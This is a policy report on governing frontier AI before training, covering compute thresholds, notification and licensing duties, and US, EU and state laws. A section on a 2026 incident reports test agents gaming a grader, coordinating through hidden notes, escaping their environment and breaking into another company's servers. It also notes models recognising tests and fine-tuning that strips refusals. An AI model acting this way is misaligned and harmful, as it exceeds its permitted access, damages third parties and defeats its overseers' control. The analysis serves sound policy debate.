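# Governing frontier AI before it is built: disclosure, registration and licensing, and how compliance could be checked

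## Why govern AI before a model is built?

Frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current ability. Pre-development governance consists of rules that bind a developer while it is still planning such a model. Most AI rules take effect later, when a company puts a finished model on the market or when someone uses it in a field that the law restricts, such as hiring or policing. Since 2023 some researchers have argued that this is too late for the most capable models, and that developers should have to tell a public authority about a large training run before it begins, or even ask permission for it. Lawmakers have also begun to consider earlier rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that in December 2026 California lawmakers introduced bills that would cover training and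 internal use, while a draft federal law would override state rules on model development for three years.

### The life of a frontier model

Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and happens in stages, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and computer code, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of these examples, and the training software gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on chosen examples or through reinforcement learning, in which the software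 rewards outputs that people or automatic checks rate as good. Finally, they connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a web browser and filters against harmful requests, and deploy it, often inside the company first and then to customers.

The pre-development stage is the time before the main pre-training run starts, when the developer picks the data, reserves computing power, estimates what the model will be able to do and decides on safeguards. The end of the stage is easy to mark. The European Union's guidelines, as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, count a model's life from "the start of the large pre-training run", and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that EU duties on developers apply from that point through every later phase. The beginning is vaguer, because planning is hard to separate from ordinary research.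 Reserving chips for a particular run is perhaps the first step an outsider could date.

The pre-training plan determines less about a model than it did a few years ago because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, improvements increasingly come from post-training. A model can also be in use long before the public hears of it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues observe in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

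Laws need a way to identify the projects they cover, and the usual one is the amount of computation in the training run. This is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 of them, while 10,000 such chips working together would need under twelve days. A compute threshold is a total above which legal duties apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and carries "systemic risk", though the developer may argue otherwise. Such a threshold suits early regulation because a developer can work out in advance whether a run will cross it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which gives 10^26 as an example, adds that the number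 is objective and that anyone who can pay for so much computation can probably afford to comply. It also notes that as methods improve, the same number of operations yields a more capable model, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

### From disclosure to permission

Proposals for the pre-development stage differ mainly in how much power they give the state.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | What the state may do |
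|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish information about its models and practices, or hand it to an authority | Demand what is missing and punish false statements |
| Pre-training notification | Tell an authority that it plans a particular large run | Ask questions and prepare, for instance by getting evaluators ready; the run needs no consent |
| Registration | Enter itself, a model or a computing cluster in an official register and keep the entry up to date | Penalise those who operate unregistered, and use the register to decide whom to inspect |
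| Training licence | Obtain permission before a covered run starts | Refuse permission, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it |

Only a licence makes the start of training depend on the state's consent. The EU rule requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. If the Commission rejects the developer's argument that the model poses no systemic risk, the developer must meet extra testing, reporting and security requirements, but it does not need permission to train. A state can also have the power to stop training without a licensing system. According to Newsweek, one of the California bills would let the state's emergency office order a developer to suspend a model's training.

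### The argument for acting early

Anderljung and colleagues, two dozen authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued in 2023 for regulating frontier models at every stage, including development. They thought licences might become warranted if models came to threaten public safety on a large scale, but that requiring them for that year's systems could be excessive. David Janků goes further in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*. He wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build at all and to demand safety guarantees before development.

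Both texts start from the weakness of pre-release tests. A general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all, and Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that users keep finding abilities the developer missed. For example, asking a model to reason step by step markedly improved its answers. Anderljung and colleagues also cited abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, though other researchers already disputed this finding. Janků adds that a model can change after it has passed. Further training on a handful of hostile examples can remove its refusals for as little as 200 dollars, and connecting it to new tools can give it abilities the original tests didn't cover.

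The evidence since then favours them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This is a good reason not to rely only on tests before release, but it does not show that an earlier check would catch what those tests miss, which Janků's argument requires. If weeks of testing a finished model cannot settle whether it is dangerous, reading the plan for it will hardly do so.

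Janků's next point is that a sufficiently advanced model might recognise a test and behave well for as long as it lasts. When he wrote, he could cite only early indications. By 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in them, so that dangerous abilities could go undetected. Here early rules have a clearer advantage, because a dataset or a monitoring plan stays the same whether or not anyone is examining it. (The people who report on it may of course lie.)

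A model can also be dangerous between training and release. A thief can steal a model that its developer has decided never to sell, and a company can use one internally for purposes that no customer sees. Anderljung and colleagues concluded from this that licensing deployment might not be enough, and that the state might also have to license development. The spread of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, which Janků cites as a case of a model getting out, is a poor example of a leak before release. Meta was already giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within a week some users had posted them online. The events of July 2026 are a much better example of danger before release, though they involved neither theft nor misuse by staff.

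### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened. In May, during reinforcement learning, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another in an internal service for software packages, and some used that service to reach the internet. One team noticed signs of this in late May. The people who handled a security alert in early July did not understand its significance. They repaired the service, the tests resumed, and within days agents were online again. Between 10 and 13 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's servers using login credentials that its users had left exposed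 and previously unknown software flaws. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 of the servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also entered OpenAI's own research systems, where an alert on 19 July led staff to discover the whole incident.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes. The agents had looked for solutions elsewhere because they were stuck on their assignments.

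Most of the activity in the Hugging Face break-in came from an OpenAI model that was never released to the public. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype "not intended for release", and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still called it internal-only in September. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available when OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, according to Fortune (2026). Its agents reproduced one of the intrusions and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Even a strict rule that took effect only at release would therefore have missed the model behind most of the activity. Anthropic and Meta said in the weeks after OpenAI's disclosure that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reported.

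The incident less clearly supports rules that apply before *training*. OpenAI had switched off many safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that the monitoring it now runs on the models' written reasoning, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A law on how companies run and monitor their unreleased models could have addressed both failings without anyone reviewing a plan for the model in advance.

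The agents' written reasoning is also relevant to the worry about models recognising tests. Some agents had the correct answer for days but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly inferred that the grading software would also check how they had found it. They had recognised a test and were trying to game it, which is different from concealing an ability, Janků's more serious worry.

### Can a company hold back a finished model?

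The last premise is that a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, with competitors close behind, will find it hard not to release it, so intervention should come before the money is spent. Janků stresses the rivalry more than the sunk cost. His example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, where engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they feared it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors. But he concedes that a laboratory that found its own model dangerous would probably not deploy it.

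Events in 2026 suggest that companies can hold models back, at least for a while. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Tech Policy Press recounts a two-week restricted rollout of GPT-5.6 and a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. So a finished model will not necessarily be released. But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had broken into another company, and Anthropic stopped only under a government order. Competition puts companies that hold back at a disadvantage and usually keeps their restraint short. That is a reason to settle the conditions for stopping before a run begins, but not nearly enough reason to forbid the run.

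### The objection that there is nothing yet to judge

Critics of early regulation reply that a regulator cannot assess a model that does not exist, and that most plans to build one will never harm anyone. They argue that the law should instead deal with how people use AI, because then there is conduct to examine and an identifiable victim. Much of that law already exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are crimes with or without AI, although it also proposes preemptive regulation for the most advanced systems.

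Critics can also quote opponents such as Anderljung and colleagues, who admitted that there was no rigorous way to predict whether a planned model would be dangerous. They also listed the risks of hasty regulation: rules that become fixed while the science is immature, burdens on safety research, an advantage for companies that already hold licences, and a new power that governments could abuse. Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma", because early action may entrench measures that do not work, while conclusive evidence may come only after serious harm.

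Rules on use also have a gap, because they work only when the law can reach the user. Anderljung and colleagues observed that criminals and hostile governments are hard to reach. In the Hugging Face case there was no customer, and the developer was the only party whose conduct a rule could have changed.

A better answer to the critics is that a regulator at this stage would be judging the company's decisions, which already exist. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what a company knows before a frontier run: its expected dates, the computation it will use, the contents of the dataset, the abilities it expects, the location and security of the computing cluster, and who will test the model and for how long. An official can check some of these facts against one another. Duration, computation, amount of data and expected ability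 should be roughly proportional, and if one is out of line, the official can ask why. The EU's guidelines rest on a similar observation, that a large run "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources" (quoted by PPC Land).

Other dangerous industries routinely check safety before a product is ready to sell. US authorities require a special certificate before anyone may test an experimental aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a study of safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe), finds that safety cases for AI rely heavily on how well the finished model behaves at deployment. Established safety practice, in aerospace engines for example, also covers whether the makers took careful decisions before and during development.

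In the spring of 2026, an official conducting such a review of OpenAI could have asked whether monitoring covered every internal test, who had the authority to stop a run, and what the agents would do when a task was impossible. OpenAI has since answered those questions itself. It now requires monitoring of all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No review of a plan would have found the unknown software flaws through which the agents escaped; OpenAI had tested that environment and believed it was sound. Judging plans is therefore a workable basis for requiring security, monitoring and a way to stop, but a much weaker one for refusing permission on the ground that a model will turn out dangerous,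 because that decision depends on a forecast.

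## What have laws and voluntary commitments required before training?

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act is the only rule in force in the United States or the European Union in December 2026 that requires a developer to tell a public authority that it is going to train a particular frontier model. A broader US federal reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office. California's legislature passed a bill with duties that began before training, but the governor vetoed it. Most of the remaining US requirements apply to the company as a whole or to the release of a model.

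### The federal reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to begin requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security, public health or the economy (section 4.2; Federal Register, 2023). A company had to describe its ongoing and planned training, its protections against theft and sabotage, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The reporting threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

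Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing capacity. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take under twelve days, but real clusters reach perhaps 40% of their maximum, so a month is more realistic.

Biden could impose these requirements without Congress because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. A person who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to 10,000 dollars or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so the prison term is presumably the stronger deterrent.

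The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security started with a mandatory survey. It sent the survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as developing or planning advanced AI models, and collected information from them, according to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). This is the clearest public evidence that frontier developers have answered a government's compulsory questions about planned training. The bureau did not name the companies or describe their answers, which the statute keeps confidential.

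In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the survey with quarterly reporting. On 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company would have had to email the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. Once it had reported, a company with nothing further to declare would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. These confirmations would have been useful because a regulator that hears nothing cannot tell whether a company is idle or evasive, and it is easier to prove that a confirmation was false than that a company failed to file a required report.

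However, the reporting schedule would not always have provided advance notice. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run in May would not have had to report it until 15 July, when the run might already be over. Most frontier runs are planned further ahead than that, so the gap would have mattered mainly for a developer that wanted to avoid giving notice.

The estimated burden was small. The bureau thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend 5,000 hours a year on paperwork in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Biden's order had defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, and the proposed rule widened this to any machines joined by a fast enough network.

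Neither the order nor the rule gave the Bureau of Industry and Security power to delay a training run. The scheme therefore combined notification before training with a report on computing clusters, and fell short of licensing. The bureau justified the rule largely by the needs of military suppliers. It wanted to know which models they could use and how reliable and secure those models were. Its announcement also mentioned misuse by foreign adversaries.

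The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The bureau had not yet made its rule final. Biden had been able to act within months because he used an executive order, but this also let Trump end the duty within hours of taking office.

Trump issued his own frontier AI order, Executive Order 14409, in June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the White House. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* explains that the order is voluntary. A developer may submit a model for government review for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners, and may ask during development whether the model qualifies. Models qualify based on a classified benchmark instead of a compute threshold. A benchmark may be a better guide to danger, but it can't be run on a model before training,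 so the scheme is of little use at that stage. The order also rules out any reading that would create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new models, as quoted in California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Belfield's list of information to share takes its title from that phrase. Each company was to decide which risks it would regard as intolerable, publish a safety framework by the next summit in February 2025, and explain what it would do if a model came near that limit. The signatories also promised not to develop a model at all if no safeguard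 could keep its risk below the limit.

No American or European law in force imposes a duty as strong as that last promise. But the company sets the limit, judges whether a model has reached it and faces no penalty for being wrong. The words "as appropriate" also leave it free to do nothing before training. The commitments apply to models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, with no compute threshold.

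Compliance has been mediocre. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a tracker that grades the signatories. Anthropic got a B minus, and the other leading developers got a C or worse. CSIS also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities such as help with bioterrorism. Both sources grade what companies publish, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes little would score badly. That seems fair for a commitment meant to reassure outsiders.

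One lasting effect of the commitments was to make it normal for AI companies to publish safety frameworks, which legislators later built their laws around.

### California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, came closest in the United States to regulating the pre-development stage. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over 100 million dollars. Developers would have had to calculate the cost using cloud computing prices at the start of training, so they would have known in advance whether the law applied.

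Before training such a model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely and write a safety and security protocol, including the tests it would use to look for critical harms. It would also have had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state's attorney general. The state would not have had to approve any of this, but starting training without a protocol would have been unlawful. No American law now in force sets such a condition on starting training.

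If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. The bill would also have required companies that rent out computing clusters to find out who their largest customers were and whether those customers intended to train a covered model.

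Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued, in a passage quoted by CSIS, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. This is a reasonable objection to the threshold, but it does not count against requiring a protocol before training instead of after it.

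The industry objected to much more than the threshold. CSIS describes the shutdown requirement as one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains it. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome. The requirement to have safeguards in place before training disappeared with the rest, although it was probably one of the cheaper parts to comply with.

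### What state law now requires

Newsom commissioned an expert report after the veto, and in September 2025 he signed a lighter law by the same senator, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should carry out the law, Ziosi (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

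When such a company starts training a new model, it must already have published a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using models internally. It does not have to tell anyone that training has started. If it uses the trained model internally, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks of that use, normally every three months. When it releases the model, it must publish a report on it. It must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten someone's life. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

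A company planning its first frontier model has even fewer obligations. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one, so a newcomer comes under the law only when training begins.

SB 53 indirectly regulates earlier stages, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. If the developer has promised in its framework to estimate a model's abilities before training, or to pause a run when a test gives a bad result, that promise becomes enforceable. But a company can avoid the legal risk by promising less.

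New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiations that brought it close to SB 53. It uses the same computation and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026. According to CSIS, it goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an outside evaluator, a requirement that legislators in California and New York included in their bills but later removed. An auditor could examine how a company plans its training runs, but neither law requires the developer to report when a run starts.

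The number of models these laws cover is uncertain. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computation, listed only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 as trained with more than 10^26 operations. The true number is almost certainly higher. Anthropic had no model on that list, yet it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests it expected the law to apply to it.

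Those published frameworks are most of what the public can see of compliance. The law exempts the summaries on internal use and the incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many the state has received or how good they are. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual figures on incidents. Ziosi writes that California still needs, among other things, to get the government enough information about serious incidents.

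### The European notification duty

The EU rule works as a pre-training notification because, under Article 52, the two-week notification period can start as soon as "it becomes known that" a model will reach 10^25 FLOP. The developer's notification must include enough information to show that the threshold applies. If the developer does not notify, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk. The article also requires the Commission to publish a list of such models.

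A developer could try to postpone the duty by claiming not to know how large a run would be. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deal with this by expecting developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. They offer two methods. The first counts hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the amount of computation, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and U the average share of that peak in actual use. For 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 30 days at 40%, the result is about 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. The second method uses the design of the model:

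C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers split their training text. A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Under the guidelines, an estimate must be accurate to within 30%. A developer can therefore do the calculation from a budget and a design document.

The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, also from July 2025, adds a timetable for companies that choose to sign it. A signatory must have a safety framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, an unredacted copy within five working days of adopting it. During development, it must run lighter tests at points it chooses in advance, such as after a given amount of training computation. The full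 report on the model's risks is due when the model goes on the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

These deadlines are generous enough that a new developer could finish a training run before handing over its framework. If it makes its estimate the day before a 30-day run starts, it may notify the Commission two weeks later, adopt a framework four weeks after that, and hand it over the following week, more than two weeks after the run ends. The gap is narrower for established signatories such as OpenAI and Google, which already have frameworks.

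The Act is also limited by its definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they are put on the market. The EU rule might therefore not have covered the internal OpenAI prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, no matter how early the duty began. Lawyers could argue that it did, because the Act's preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to its obligations.

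### Enforcement in Europe since August 2026

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures, and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

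The Commission used the new powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A request for information is a mild measure, but having to explain safety practices to an authority that can fine the company is different from describing them in a blog post.

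On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned developers that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall their models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). All three measures apply to the European market, so they would hurt a company that wants European customers but would not physically stop a training run in Texas.

There is little public evidence that companies have filed notifications under Article 52. The closest evidence concerns incident reports, which the Act also requires from developers. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but 高 quotes Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, complaining that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. If the blog post did come first, the reporting system did not give the Commission early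 warning of the most serious incident so far.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page accord. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

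These promises cover training but not the stage before it, so they begin later than the ones made in Seoul. Training is the right stage to cover given what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer, since an internal team that tested whether monitoring covered reinforcement learning might have caught the agents' notes in May. Much depends on how the auditors work, but the accord is vague about this. They report to the company's own board, and no public authority has a right to see their findings.

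*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed on in early December and the White House then published. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting. No date applies to the auditors' findings.

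Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) accurately summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Still, outsiders will be able to check by February whether six companies have named their auditors, which is more than they could check after Seoul. The signatories also accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

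### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the Commerce Department could change. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, much as California requires, and report incidents to an under secretary of commerce. The very largest developers would also have to hire independent verifiers for ongoing assessments. The department would license the verifiers, but not the developers or their training runs.

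If it passed, the bill would give the federal government a more lasting source of information about frontier companies than Biden's order did, because a later president could not revoke a law alone. None of the provisions Restrepo lists would restore the order's central requirement, advance notice of planned training runs. The bill also has very little time, because it will lapse if it has not passed when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

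Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act as part of a wider plan, the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would override state rules on model development for three years. Newsweek notes that nobody has formally introduced the draft. Its supporters want a single national standard, and its effect on pre-development rules would depend on what that standard contained. If Congress required only published frameworks and incident reports, the draft could block two stricter California bills of December 2026, AB 1 and SB 27, without replacing them with any duty that applies before training. Three years is a long time in this field, given that Biden's order came just over three years before the California bills.

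According to Mills, a bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to 250,000 dollars per violation per day. At the full daily rate, penalties for a continuing violation would reach SB 53's maximum for a single violation in four days.

### Where each duty stood in December 2026

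| Instrument | Duty closest to the start of training | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | | | |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold | 10^25 FLOP | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a company-wide safety framework | 10^26 FLOP and 500 million dollars in revenue | Applies since January 2026 |
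| **Enacted more recently** | | | |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a company-wide safety framework | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adopt a safety framework and hire an outside evaluator | Frontier developers | Approved 2026 |
| **Voluntary** | | | |
| Seoul commitments | Assess risks before and during training "as appropriate" | None in FLOP | Since May 2024, no penalty |
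| EU Code of Practice | Have a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission | 10^25 FLOP | Since July 2025, binds signatories only by their own choice |
| Executive Order 14409 | Ask whether a model under development qualifies for review | Classified benchmark | Since June 2026, no penalty |
| White House Accord | Monitor models during training, with internal and external checks | None in FLOP | First deadlines 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
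| **Revoked, vetoed or never final** | | | |
| Executive Order 14110 | Report planned training runs and large clusters | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for biological data | Revoked January 2025 |
| Commerce Department rule | Report every quarter on runs planned for the next six months | 10^26 FLOP | Proposed September 2024, never in force |
| California SB 1047 | Have security, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol before training | 10^26 FLOP and 100 million dollars in training cost | Vetoed September 2024 |
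| **Proposed** | | | |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; the largest developers hire licensed verifiers | 10^26 FLOP | In House committees, lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| Great American AI Act | Would override state rules on model development for three years | Not applicable | Discussion draft |

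## Which projects should be covered, and from what moment?

Supporters of the compute thresholds in force, 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California, like them partly because they exempt almost all developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), drawing on Heim and Koessler's (2024) defence of thresholds, calls such a threshold an "initial filter" that identifies models for closer examination. Officials then need other evidence to decide what to do about those models. The filter can be crude, but when rules apply before training, it has to identify the right projects in time.

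### Estimating the size of a run

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D estimates training compute (C) from the number of weights (P) and training tokens (D). The factor is 6 because, for each token, a chip performs about two operations per weight to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

P has to be the number of weights used for each token, which in many recent models is only a small share of the total. A model that uses 50 billion of its trillion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold. Counting all trillion weights would give 1.2 × 10^26, above California's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer the short formula only for some "dense" models, which use every weight for every token. For other designs, a developer can multiply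 the operations in each pass through the model by the number of passes.

Training compute can be estimated from hardware. If a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100), and achieves 40% of that peak, the cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second. It passes 10^25 FLOP in about 3 days and 10^26 in about 29.

### Plan, start or crossing

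A law can require a report when the developer plans to cross the threshold, when the run starts, or when the total actually crosses.

The moment a run crosses the compute threshold is the easiest of these to define but the least useful, because the report can fall due after the run has ended. If the developer in the example had two weeks from the crossing to report, its report would be due on day 17 for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and on day 43 for 10^26. But a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have ended on day 12, and one of 1.2 × 10^26 on day 35. Larger clusters make this worse, since with a million such chips the developer would pass even the higher threshold in three days.

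The EU rule avoids much of the problem, because the two-week limit can start running before the training run begins. But a developer that made its estimate the evening before the 4 × 10^25 run could report after the run ended and still meet the limit. The Commission would then have to rely on the Act's other requirement, that the developer notify "without delay".

A duty that applies from the start of the training run is easy to date from a cluster's records, but it gives officials no time to prepare. The guidelines describe the large pre-training run as the one that builds a model's general abilities, which may follow smaller experimental runs. A company that trained in instalments could dispute which instalment that was. A duty tied only to pre-training would also miss a large reinforcement learning run on an existing model, and OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another during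 reinforcement learning.

The remaining option is to apply the rule once a company plans to develop a model, as Biden's order did by covering companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" one. Plans change, however, and a company can deny having had one. A rule could therefore require notice a fixed time before training starts, say 30 days, and treat a decision to assign chips to a training run as evidence of a plan. Large developers own their clusters or lease them for years, so the useful record is this internal decision, not the contract for the chips.

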